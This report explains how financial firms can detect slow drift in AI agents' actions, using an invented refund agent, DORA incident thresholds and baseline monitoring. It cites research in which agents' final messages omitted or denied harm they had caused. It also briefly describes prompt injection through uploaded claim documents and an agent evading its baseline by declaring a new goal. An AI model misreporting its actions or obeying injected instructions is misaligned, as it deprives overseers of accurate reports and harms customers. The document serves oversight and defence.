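# Detecting harmful drift in AI agents' actions at financial firms before losses become material

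## How small wrong actions by an agent add up

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks in several steps and uses tools to act on other systems. It can, for example, look up an account, write to a customer, change a record or start a payment. Banks, insurers and brokers have begun to give agents work that consists of many similar decisions, each involving little money. When an agent gets slightly worse at this work, it makes the same sort of mistake a little more often. The losses grow by hundreds or thousands of euros a day, but no single incident stands out, so they can go unnoticed until somebody totals them.

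A firm can find such a change early by counting how often the agent takes each kind of action and looking for a lasting shift in the counts. Factories have monitored their production lines in much the same way for about a century. In both settings, a monitor sensitive enough to find a small change quickly will sometimes give false alarms, and staff have to investigate each one.

### What agents do at financial firms

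Some of the work banks are giving agents already seems to consist of many small decisions. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), NatWest said in December 2025 that it was testing agents that investigate and analyse customer complaints, and JPMorgan was using agents in its back office.

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes a fraud detection agent at a large international bank. The agent continuously searches for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for catching them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first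 half of its 2026 financial year. However, nobody checks each of the millions of daily payments to which the rules apply. A rule that is slightly too broad could block a few honest customers every hour without looking wrong to the analysts who review it.

Estimates of how many financial firms use agents vary considerably by survey. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of the firms it surveyed worldwide were adopting them, with 29% still piloting and 23% further along. The fieldwork ran between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fintech News Switzerland, so the figure is old for this field. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British conduct regulator, published a newer figure in their fourth AI survey on 26 October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire,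 80% had deployed agents, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports. The two percentages do not show a trend, because the first sample is global and the second consists of British firms that chose to take part.

In the British survey, only 2% of the firms, or about two of them, had agents with broad autonomy. Most agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). By contrast, a Cloud Security Alliance report cited by CIO Dive found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The two surveys almost certainly used different definitions of autonomy.

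An agent that settles refunds by itself is ahead of common practice in Britain, but the FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Small errors can still add up when a person makes the final decision. The Financial Stability Board lists over-reliance and automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's answer) among the factors that weaken human oversight. If a clerk accepts nearly everything an agent recommends, customers get nearly the same outcomes as if the agent had acted alone.

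Monitoring has not kept up. In the British survey, controls on data risk before deployment were more common than monitoring and review afterwards. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 52% of 1,754 business and government leaders across all industries said they monitor most or all of their agents live. EY sells consulting services in this area, and live monitoring can mean only that a log is available for someone to read.

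### The refund agent

In this invented example, a bank's agent handles 2,000 customer refund claims a day and ends each case with one of six actions. One night, the supplier of the agent's language model updates the model without telling the bank. From the next morning, the agent closes twice as many cases without a decision and escalates correspondingly fewer to a person.

| Action | Share before | Cases a day before | Share after | Cases a day after |
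|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 30% | 600 | 30% | 600 |
| Partial refund | 15% | 300 | 15% | 300 |
| Decline | 25% | 500 | 25% | 500 |
| Ask for documents | 20% | 400 | 20% | 400 |
| Escalate to a person | 9% | 180 | 8% | 160 |
| Close without a decision | 1% | 20 | 2% | 40 |

Closing a case without a decision is sometimes right, for instance when a customer has sent the same claim twice. But the 20 extra closures a day are all wrong, because a member of staff should have seen those cases. Each one costs the bank 60 euros in redress, so the update costs 1,200 euros a day.

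The time until the loss reaches a given level L is

T = L ÷ (n × d × c),

where n is the number of cases a day, d the rise in the share of wrong actions and c the cost of each. For a level of 100,000 euros this gives 100,000 ÷ (2,000 × 0.01 × 60), or 83.3 days, and the bank passes the mark during the 84th day. By that evening the agent has handled 168,000 cases since the update and wrongly closed 1,680 of them.

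The formula also shows that losses build faster with more cases or a larger rise in the error rate. With 20,000 cases a day, losses from the same fault would pass 100,000 euros on the ninth day. With 2,000 cases a day and a rise of a tenth of a percentage point, there would be two more wrong closures a day. Losses would then take more than two years to pass that amount, and the change would be far harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

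Very little of this appears in the figures a manager normally watches. The bank pays out as much in refunds as before and declines as many claims. Apart from the closures, the only visible change is that staff receive 20 fewer cases a day, a fall of 11%, which looks like a small success for the agent. The redress reaches the accounts only after customers have complained and the bank has accepted that they were right. Some customers will take weeks to complain and others never will, so the accounts show the harm late and only in part.

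### Why checking each action is not enough

Most controls on agents apply to one action at a time. They check whether the agent has permission for it, whether the amount is under a limit, or whether a person has approved it. Reuters (2026) reported that the Financial Stability Board's proposals include human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. That control is sensible, but it would not catch the refund agent's fault, because the agent is allowed to close cases and closing one moves no money.

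In *MI9*, a design for supervising agents while they run, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) of Barclays' model-risk department argue more generally that rule-based controls often miss shifts in which each action looks legitimate and only the cumulative pattern reveals the risk. Their examples are a trading agent that gradually adopts more aggressive strategies and a risk-management agent that gradually relaxes its thresholds under market pressure. They also propose checks on the order of steps within a task, such as a rule that a manager must approve a transfer within 60 seconds. These checks catch a skipped approval, but they would not flag the refund agent if closing a case without escalating it is a permitted path, because only the frequency of that path has changed. To detect such changes, they add a separate component that compares the frequencies of an agent's events and tool calls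 with a baseline for the same goal.

A language model wrote all 1,033 scenarios used to test the whole design. The argument does not depend on this test, but the results are not evidence of how often such drift occurs at a real bank.

Reading a sample of cases is of limited help in detecting this drift. Suppose a reviewer at the refund bank reads 20 randomly chosen cases a day, one in a hundred. On average, the reviewer sees one of the extra wrong closures every five days. Each looks like an ordinary slip, which the reviewer corrects, and the customer gets 60 euros. The reviewer can judge every case correctly and still not notice that the rate of closures has doubled, because someone has to count closures across cases to see that.

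Amount limits and required approvals work better than frequency monitoring against a single catastrophic action. If the agent sent 100,000 euros to the wrong account in one payment, either control could stop it. A monitor that tracks how often the agent takes each type of action would be nearly useless, because one action among 2,000 barely changes the day's proportions and the money would be gone before the count was complete. A firm needs both kinds of control. From here on, this report covers losses that build up slowly.

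### Drift, alarm, incident

An agent's action distribution is the share of its actions in each category, as in the table, or the spread of their amounts, over a stated period. The reference distribution is the one expected when the agent works as approved, shown here in the "before" column. Drift is a lasting change from the reference distribution, whether or not it does harm, so a single unusual day does not count.

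Suppose the bank launches a travel card whose holders tend to submit claims without receipts. The share of cases in which the agent asks for documents rises from 20% to 24% and stays there. This is drift, but the agent is acting correctly. Drift is harmful when it raises the rate or cost of wrong actions, as the extra closures do. The counts alone don't show whether drift is harmful, and a harmless four-point shift is much easier to see than a one-point shift that costs 1,200 euros a day.

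An alarm occurs when a monitoring statistic crosses its limit. The simplest statistic would be the number of closures each day, which averages 20 when the agent works as approved. The count varies from day to day, and chance alone will occasionally push it over the limit. This is a false alarm, because the underlying distribution has not changed. An alarm caused by the travel card would not be false in this sense, because the distribution did change, but staff would spend as long investigating it and find nothing to repair.

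Detection delay is the number of actions, or the time, between the start of a change and the alarm. If the alarm comes ten days after the update, the delay is ten days or 20,000 actions, and the bank has lost 12,000 euros. A lower limit would have triggered the alarm sooner but also caused more false alarms. False alarms matter even when customers' money is at stake, because people who have investigated nine alarms and found nothing may give the tenth only a glance.

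An alarm is evidence of a change. It leads to an incident only when the bank records the problem and handles it as one, by putting someone in charge, stopping or restricting the agent, and looking for affected customers. Reporting rules add a materiality threshold, the level of harm, such as clients affected or money lost, at which an incident is serious enough to report. In the example, 100,000 euros serves as the threshold. A bank that waits for losses to reach it has in effect chosen a detection delay of 84 days. If the bank instead opens an incident on the twelfth day, with 14,400 euros lost, it has a sub-threshold incident, meaning one where the harm is still below the materiality threshold.

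### Where drift comes from

The refund agent's trouble began with a model update, and many firms face the same risk. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms used internal workflows built on outside companies' foundation models (large general-purpose models). The Financial Stability Board lists version changes as a cause of degrading performance and adds that reverting to the earlier version can be difficult or impossible. Firms often know only what a supplier tells them about its model. In the British survey, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for the third-party systems they rated highly material.

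Often the firm makes the change itself. Someone rewrites the agent's instructions (its prompt) to make its letters shorter, and the new wording happens to make it less likely to escalate cases. A tool can also stop working properly. For example, the service that fetches merchants' records begins to time out, and the agent closes cases for lack of information. Neither change looks like a new model, so neither may trigger new testing. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA's 2026 review of how firms use AI found that some had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

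An agent's action distribution can also change because the cases change, even if the agent does not. If an airline fails, for example, a third of all claims might concern cancelled flights for a month. The agent may treat each kind of claim just as before and still produce a different action distribution. This shift may be harmless, but the Financial Stability Board warns that models trained on historical data may do worse in new market conditions, so an unfamiliar mix of cases can also bring new errors.

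Attackers cause drift on purpose. Claimants may find wording that gets a refund and share it, or hide instructions to the agent in the documents they upload (prompt injection). They have a strong incentive to keep each claim small. The share of full refunds then rises slowly from 30%, and the attackers will change their approach if the bank starts refusing their claims.

The agent's own past actions are the last common source. The Financial Stability Board points out that biased outcomes can become new data that influence later decisions, which entrenches the bias. If the refund agent looks up how similar past cases ended, every wrong closure becomes a precedent for the next one. The 84-day figure assumes that closures jump to 2% and stay there. With this feedback, they would keep rising, and the bank would have less time.

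## What reporting rules count as an incident

The 100,000-euro threshold used for the refund agent comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), where it is one of six thresholds and never determines on its own whether an incident is major. DORA has applied to banks, insurers, brokers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It requires them to record their IT incidents and report the major ones to a supervisor. When an agent drifts slowly, it can be harder to tell whether there is an incident than whether the incident is major.

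### DORA's definition of an incident

Under DORA, an ICT-related (information and communication technology) incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that the firm did not plan. It must compromise the security of the firm's network and information systems and have an adverse impact on data or on the services the firm provides. *How does DORA define “ICT-related incident”?* (2025), a note by the German supervisor BaFin, joins the two effects with "and", so both are required.

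The refund bank did not plan its supplier's update, which made a service worse because customers who should have had an answer got none. Whether the update compromised the security of the bank's systems is open to argument. DORA takes its definition of security from the EU's general cybersecurity directive, where it means a system's ability to withstand anything that could compromise its data or services, not only a break-in. Firms do report ordinary faults. In their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, counted 51% of the year's major incidents as system failures and only 10% as cybersecurity incidents.

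However, the refund agent is still running, its records are accurate, and the bank has authorised it to close cases. A lawyer could argue that its decisions got worse while the system's security stayed intact, and the definition does not clearly rule out that reading.

The argument is weaker if the refunds concern payments. DORA separately defines an "operational or security payment-related incident", and Advisera's *DORA Chapter 1 Article 3* reproduces the definition. It covers unplanned events, "whether ICT-related or not", that adversely affect payment-related data or services, and it has no condition about security. A wrongly closed claim over a disputed card payment plausibly fits, but the definition applies only to banks, payment institutions, e-money institutions and account information services. An insurer whose claims agent developed the same fault could use only the ICT-related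 definition, so the fault could be an incident at a bank but arguably not at an insurer.

Both definitions require an adverse impact, so drift alone satisfies neither. The shift that followed the travel card harmed nobody, so there was no incident to record. The extra closures harmed customers from the first morning, but after an alarm on the twelfth day, somebody would still have to read the closed cases to establish that. The bank would then have an incident that had begun on the first day.

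DORA requires firms to record all their ICT-related incidents, including those below the materiality thresholds, and to set up early warning indicators. *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules on incident management, adds that a firm's plans must cover internal escalation, including ICT-related customer complaints. Firms must also report at least the major incidents to senior management. None of these duties specifies how large a change in an agent's behaviour should count as a warning.

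The European Commission proposed amendments to DORA on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The package's main change for incidents would be a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. The definition of an ICT-related incident is unchanged in the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), so the proposal would not settle whether an agent's worsening decisions compromise security.

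### The test for a major incident

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which supplements DORA, sets the thresholds. Under Article 8, an incident is major if it has affected critical services and either meets at least two of the other thresholds or somebody has gained malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may lead to data losses.

"Critical services" is a broad category that includes any financial service that requires authorisation or that authorities supervise, as well as the IT systems behind a firm's critical or important functions. Refunding disputed payments would probably qualify at a bank, but using an agent to sort internal post probably would not.

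The table sets out the thresholds and how the refund agent's fault compares with each.

| Threshold | What meets it | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved in the service; transactions above 10% of the daily average by number or by value; or any client or counterpart that the firm has identified as relevant | Not through client numbers; perhaps through transactions |
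| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; actual or likely inability to meet regulatory requirements; or an actual or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business | Once several customers complain |
| Duration and downtime | An incident longer than 24 hours, or downtime longer than 2 hours in ICT services that support critical or important functions | On the second day |
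| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more EU member states | Only if affected customers or branches are in other countries |
| Data losses | An effect on data that harms business objectives or regulatory compliance, or malicious access that may result in data losses | Probably not |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses that have exceeded, or are likely to exceed, 100,000 euros | On the 84th day, from redress alone |

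The bank gets almost no warning from counting affected clients. If the service's clients are the people who file claims, the extra closures affect 1% of them, however long the fault lasts. At 20 clients a day, it would take almost 14 years to reach the alternative limit of 100,000 clients.

The condition on transactions is less clear. It compares the number of affected transactions with a daily average, and the regulation contains no instruction to divide the affected number by the days the incident has lasted. If the bank counts each claim as a transaction, the limit is ten percent of a day's 2,000 claims, or 200, and the running total of wrong closures passes it on the eleventh day. But if the bank compares the closures with all its card payments, say 400,000 a day, the limit becomes 40,000 and the same fault would take more than five years to reach it. The bank could also object that no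 money moves when the agent closes a claim, so there is no transaction to count.

The 24-hour duration threshold hardly distinguishes one drift from another, since any lasting change will exceed it. A firm measures duration from when the incident occurred. If it learns that the incident began before anyone detected it, the firm measures from the first record in its logs. If it cannot determine when the incident occurred, it measures from detection. A firm with poor logs may therefore report a shorter duration than a firm with good ones.

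The refund bank has already met the duration threshold and needs to meet only one more. The latest plausible date for that is the 84th day, but complaints may lead it to meet one sooner. If someone in the complaints department notices on the 25th day that a dozen customers have written about closed claims, the bank meets the reputation threshold, which covers repeated complaints from different clients. The incident is then major if refunds are a critical service, even though the loss is only 30,000 euros at that point. The bank might meet the reputation threshold even earlier if the closures broke a legal deadline for answering claims.

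The bank can also reach the economic threshold before redress alone adds up to 100,000 euros. Firms count staff costs, lost revenue, legal advice and communication as well as compensation, and they are not allowed to subtract money they recover. The threshold is also met if the total is "likely to exceed" 100,000 euros, so applying it partly depends on a forecast. If the bank finds the fault on the twelfth day and stops the agent, it owes 14,400 euros in redress and has 480 closed cases to review, which should keep the total well below the threshold. If it leaves the agent running because the supplier cannot restore the old model, it can expect to pass 100,000 euros in about ten weeks, so it arguably meets the threshold already.

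If a claimant hid instructions in an uploaded document and made the agent reveal other customers' records, the bank might have to treat that as malicious access that may lead to data losses. If critical services were also affected, the incident would be major without meeting the ordinary thresholds, even if the attacker took very little money. Claimants who merely discover a wording that gets refunds approved have probably not gained access to anything, so the bank would apply the ordinary thresholds to their effect on the agent.

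According to the European Supervisory Authorities, a firm must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report. On a natural reading, the 24 hours do not start with an alarm, when the firm knows only that something has changed, but they may well start when someone reviews the cases and reports their findings.

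### One continuing incident or many small ones

DORA's definition of an incident includes "a series of linked events". One update caused all the extra closures, so it is simplest to treat them as a single incident that began with the update.

A bank might instead log each closure separately as staff find it. The European Commission's rule on recurring incidents covers this situation. Incidents that are not major individually count together as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and collectively pass the Article 8 test. Firms must check for such groups every month, except for microenterprises and certain small firms with simplified duties. According to the explanatory recital, the rule exists because repeated minor incidents with a similar cause can point to significant weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and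 risk. A firm that finds such a group reports it in aggregated form, under the provision in Springflod's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025).

The refund agent's losses come to the same total whether the firm treats them as one continuing incident or as a series of recurring ones. The totals can differ when the drift is slower. Two extra wrong closures a day cost 120 euros, or about 22,000 euros in six months. Treated as one continuing incident, the fault would pass the economic threshold of 100,000 euros after more than two years. Treated as recurring incidents, it might never pass it if the firm counts only losses from the past six months. The six-month period clearly applies to how often the incidents must occur, but it is less clear whether it also limits which losses count. If it does, a recurring fault has to cost about 550 euros a day to reach the threshold.

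The phrase "same apparent root cause" is similarly hard to apply. Suppose the supplier updates its model in January, March and May, and each update causes a month of wrong closures before staff correct the agent's instructions. Each episode costs the bank 36,000 euros, for a total of 108,000. The bank has one major incident if the root cause is the supplier's habit of updating without notice, but if each update counts as a separate cause, the losses are not added together and no episode meets the economic threshold.

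The larger weakness is that the monthly review covers only what the firm has recorded as incidents. The refund bank's reviewer corrects wrong closures as ordinary slips and doesn't log them as incidents, so the recurrence rule has no small incidents to combine.

### The major incidents of 2025

The first full set of reports under DORA suggests that small incidents reach supervisors. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, and more than 60% came from banks. Almost 60% of the incidents affected no clients or fewer than 1,000. About 32% affected no transactions, and another 26% affected fewer than 1,000. Almost 40% of the reports gave no costs, and around 10% gave costs below 1,000 euros.

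The refund agent's fault, which has harmed 240 customers by the twelfth day, would not be unusually small among these incidents, because an incident can be major without much measurable loss. The two criteria that firms met most often were duration or downtime, and the effect on clients, counterparts and transactions.

The European Supervisory Authorities suggest another explanation, that firms may have detected and contained the problems before they spread. That is possible, but the data cannot establish it, because nobody knows how large the incidents would otherwise have become. A bank that already reports incidents with no affected clients has some reason to resist also reporting every change in an agent's behaviour. Recording those changes internally would answer that objection, because it would not add to the reports sent to supervisors.

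The cost figures call for particular caution. The cost field was empty in a further 15% of reports, and many of the zeros may be mistakes, because firms are supposed to count the time staff spend handling an incident. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. The analysis also leaves out about 15% of the incidents notified in 2025 because their final reports had not arrived by early February 2026.

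The data have a more basic gap for drifting agents. Firms choose the root cause from five broad categories: malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external event. An incident caused by a supplier's model update could fit three of them, and none identifies AI. Failures at outside companies caused 29% of major incidents, but that figure includes power cuts and payment-system outages as well as software failures. Above all, the reports cover only incidents that firms noticed and classified as major, so an agent that closed too many cases throughout 2025 would not appear in them if nobody noticed.

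### The AI Act, the OECD and the American rule

The EU's AI Act has its own, narrower reporting duty. In draft guidelines from September 2025, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and requires reporting only of serious ones. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report them. The EU has postponed the requirements for those systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as National Law Review reported in July 2026, so the duty will probably have little practical effect in finance before then.

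A refund agent is unlikely ever to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in finance mainly covers assessing people's creditworthiness and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. If a credit-scoring agent gradually refused more applicants from one ethnic group, the discrimination could make the drift a serious incident under the Act, even if the bank lost no money. The same drift might be hard to classify under DORA, since the bank's systems would still be working and its costs might be close to zero.

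Under the American banking regulators' rule of November 2021, a bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded its operations, or is reasonably likely to. The incident must involve actual harm to an information system or the information in it. The disruption must affect, for example, the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers, or a business line whose failure would cost it material revenue. Wrongly closing 20 of 2,000 claims a day would fall far short of this threshold, and the rule has no equivalent of DORA's provision for recurring incidents.

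None of these duties has a category for a change that has not yet caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included one in its 2024 paper on AI incident terms. The paper defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. An alarm that nobody has investigated fits the definition of a hazard reasonably well. The distinction is useful for a firm's own records, but the OECD's definitions impose no obligations.

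### Harms that criteria assess one at a time

DORA's provision for adding up small incidents is unusual among rules that apply to AI. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied whether incident criteria catch what they should. They wrote eight criteria of their own, drawing on the AI Act, DORA, and reporting systems in fields such as public health and nuclear safety. These criteria sort incidents into those that need an international response, those that warrant only an alert, and those that need neither.

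They then worked through ten documented incidents, asking which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence would have been available at the time. They also varied the details to see when the answer would change. Five incidents called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no response.

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that accumulates. In one case, users of an image generator made sexualised pictures of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Another case involved psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. No single image or conversation was severe enough to pass the threshold. Both cases qualified only because, under one criterion, assessors group incidents with a common root cause and judge them together.

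Gomez and colleagues note that DORA requires firms to combine related incidents. They found no such step in the AI Act or in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. SB 53 refers to "a single incident".

Grouping did not solve the problem of harms the researchers call "standing conditions", which continue at a low level across a large population with no clear beginning or end. Such a harm could leave the trigger permanently on, making it uninformative, or never meet the criteria and so go unnoticed. The researchers propose that firms measure the normal rate of harm and escalate when it rises abnormally, much as banks compare fraud losses with a baseline and act when they exceed a set tolerance.

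This comes close to what the refund bank needs. Some wrong closures will occur even when the agent works as approved, and a bank that opened an incident for each one would soon ignore them. The doubling of the rate is what matters. Gomez and colleagues warn that a baseline requires plenty of consistent data, which is scarce for recorded AI incidents. The bank is in a better position than the companies in the study because its refund agent produces 2,000 logged decisions a day. The bank also eventually hears from its customers, whereas many AI developers cannot see what happens to people after a conversation ends.

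However, the study is modest evidence. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often criteria fail, and the researchers chose them to cover particular kinds of risk. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of the incidents differently. None of the ten involved an agent at a financial firm, and the proposal for monitoring against a tolerance has not been tested.

### What supervisors now expect of agents

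Supervisors have begun to ask for more than the reporting rules require. The Financial Stability Board issued the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the board strengthened its recommendations on agents after consultation. They now call for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The board also dropped a draft line that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

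Another passage in the final version is more relevant to drift than the approval triggers, which would not catch the refund agent's fault. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports the board's view that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. The board also recommends that firms assess the risks of each use of AI at the start and again afterwards. A firm that follows this advice would have to check whether an agent still behaves as it did when the firm approved it. The board cannot compel anyone to do so, because its practices take effect only through national authorities and firms.

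In Britain, the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the regulator proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones in proportion to their circumstances. Good practice includes monitoring customer outcomes to spot and deal with problems quickly, having clear escalation routes, and training oversight staff. The FCA also found firms that had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it. Staff at those firms had no clear way to raise risks when they emerged.

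An alarm would achieve little at such a firm, however good its statistics, because nobody would have the job of acting on it.

The FCA wants firms to report more than DORA's definition covers. According to The Paypers, the regulator said that incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near misses, and that agents require "continuous, conditional assurance". A near miss causes no actual harm. If staff noticed the change in the refund agent while they were still checking its closures before letting them take effect, no customer would lose money and there would be no incident under DORA, but the FCA might still expect a report. Firms are left to judge how large a failure has to be to count as "significant". The FCA's Principles for Businesses already require them to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told about, so the FCA can expect reports of near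 misses without making a new rule.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes the page as a reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the firm and its senior managers. Similarly, a recital in the EU's DORA states that the authorities' oversight of critical technology providers does not replace a firm's own duty to manage the risks of using them. A bank whose supplier changes a model overnight must therefore check for itself how the change has affected its customers.

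## Turning an agent's logs into a distribution

To find out how its supplier's update affected customers, the refund bank needs to compare counts of the agent's actions before and after the change. It has to choose which actions to count, which records to use and which earlier period to compare with. It also needs a measure of how much the counts differ, and a limit for that measure. The limit is easy to get wrong. The refund agent's harmful action has doubled, but the change scores only about 0.008 on the index that banks commonly use for such comparisons, well below the customary limit of 0.1.

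### What to record

The simplest thing to count is how each case ended, which gives the six categories used so far. The table lists other records worth keeping and a change each could reveal.

| Record | Change it could reveal in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Final action on each claim, including "none" | Closures rise and escalations fall |
| Tool calls, including failed ones | The service that fetches merchants' records times out more often |
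| Amount claimed and amount paid | Partial refunds get smaller, although there are as many as before |
| Order of steps | The agent decides before it has opened the customer's documents |
| Escalations, with the reason | One kind of claim no longer reaches staff |
| Reversals by staff and claims that customers reopen | More of the agent's decisions turn out to be wrong |
| Version of the model, prompt and tools | A shift begins on the day of an update |
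| Type of claim and customer segment | The fault affects only some customers |

In MI9, Wang and colleagues sort an agent's events into three kinds: internal steps such as setting a goal, actions on outside systems, and exchanges with people or other agents. A firm can't always log all three. Some agent software exposes the internal steps, but software that only passes requests to a supplier's model mostly exposes actions. The actions would be enough to detect the refund agent's fault.

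Sequences of steps are harder to count than final actions because so many are possible. *Agent Drift* (2026) compares sequences using the Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another. If an agent normally looks up the account, opens the receipt and decides, skipping the receipt gives a distance of one. The paper also compares how often agents choose each tool and which values they pass to it.

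Reversals are the closest thing to a direct record of error, but they arrive late and only for cases somebody has checked. The "none" category keeps claims that time out in the count. If 50 claims a day time out and the bank counts only completed actions, those claims are left out and the remaining shares still add up to 100%. The bank should start from the claims it received, so that 2,000 claims always give 2,000 outcomes.

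Version labels help to date a change, but an unchanged label is weak evidence that the agent is unchanged, because a supplier can change a model's behaviour without renaming it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, cites research that found such changes in ChatGPT's accuracy and style.

### Counting from the systems the agent acts on

An agent often ends a case with a message about what it has done. These messages are easy to count, but they are least reliable when the agent has caused harm. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt publicly reported agent failures as offline simulations, a project they call ROGUE-AI. They used code to determine whether harm had occurred, by inspecting files, database rows, the payment ledger, sent mail and the network log. The agent's final message omitted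 or denied the harm in 57% of harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (77 of 136) and 37% with GPT-5.6-luna (18 of 49).

The agent was not necessarily hiding anything, since it may not have recognised the problem. The researchers also examined 164 harmful sessions of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agent's text never named the hazard before the harmful step. The percentages come from simulated sessions in which harm had already occurred, so they do not indicate how often a bank's agent misdescribes routine work.

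Still, errors like these would hide much of the drift from a monitor that relies on the agent's messages. Suppose the refund agent described 57% of its extra wrong closures as escalations. A count of its messages would show closures rising from 20 a day to about 29 instead of 40, and daily escalations falling by about 9 instead of 20. The bank should count closures in its case system, payments in its ledger and letters on its mail server. It should count an escalation only when the case is in a staff member's queue. The agent's messages are still worth keeping, because a growing number of mismatches between messages and records would be a warning.

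Records from other systems can also change in meaning. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scoring. A scoring model treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender then checks the whole population for marketing, which adds an enquiry to everybody's record and makes everybody look riskier. Similarly, if the refund bank's IT department split one closing code into two, the agent's distribution would shift overnight without any change in its decisions.

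### Choosing the reference distribution

The reference distribution should come from a period in which staff have checked a sample of the agent's cases and found them acceptable. Otherwise, the bank may compare later behaviour with a baseline that contains unnoticed faults. Thirty days would give the refund bank 60,000 cases, which is enough for the overall shares but less adequate for seasonal patterns. If Mondays bring the weekend's disputed purchases, each Monday should be compared with other Mondays, and 30 days contain only four or five. In the agent's first year, the bank has no data from an earlier January, so it would have to rely on older records of how staff handled similar claims or accept wider limits for a while.

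The mix of cases can also change within a season, as in the earlier example of the failed airline. Suppose flight claims normally make up 10% of the total. The agent asks for documents in 38% of flight claims and 18% of all others, which gives the usual 20% overall. If flight claims rise to a third of the total, the overall share rises to 24.7% without any change in the agent. The bank can allow for this by recalculating the reference for each day's mix:

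expected share of an action = sum over claim types of (today's share of the type × the action's reference share within the type).

The airline's failure causes no drift relative to this reference. The adjustment works only for claim types that the bank records, and it doesn't show whether the agent handles flight claims well.

MI9 similarly keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because the same agent may properly act differently when it pursues different goals. If the refund agent both decides claims and answers questions about their progress, a combined baseline would make a busy day for questions look like drift. When an agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour is consistent with that goal. Without this check, a manipulated agent could avoid being compared with its old baseline by announcing that its goal had changed. For a goal with no history,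 MI9 borrows a baseline from a similar goal where possible, and otherwise starts with conservative thresholds that it refines as data arrive.

A reference that updates itself can absorb the drift it is meant to detect. If the refund bank always compared today with the previous 30 days, faulty days would begin to enter the reference on the second day of the fault. After 30 days, the reference would contain only faulty days. Measured drift would return to zero, even though the bank would have lost 36,000 euros and the agent would still be closing twice as many cases as it should. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the run being tested out of its own reference, so that an anomalous run cannot mask its own deviation. That protects against one bad day but not against a month of them. To detect slow drift, the reference has to stay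 fixed until a person has checked and approved the new behaviour.

### What averages hide

An overall average mostly reflects the common, easy cases. Boston and colleagues describe a system with a mean accuracy of 87% that may be reliable on routine tasks but fail unpredictably on complex ones, where errors do the most damage. A bank could watch such an average for months without learning whether its own system fails this way.

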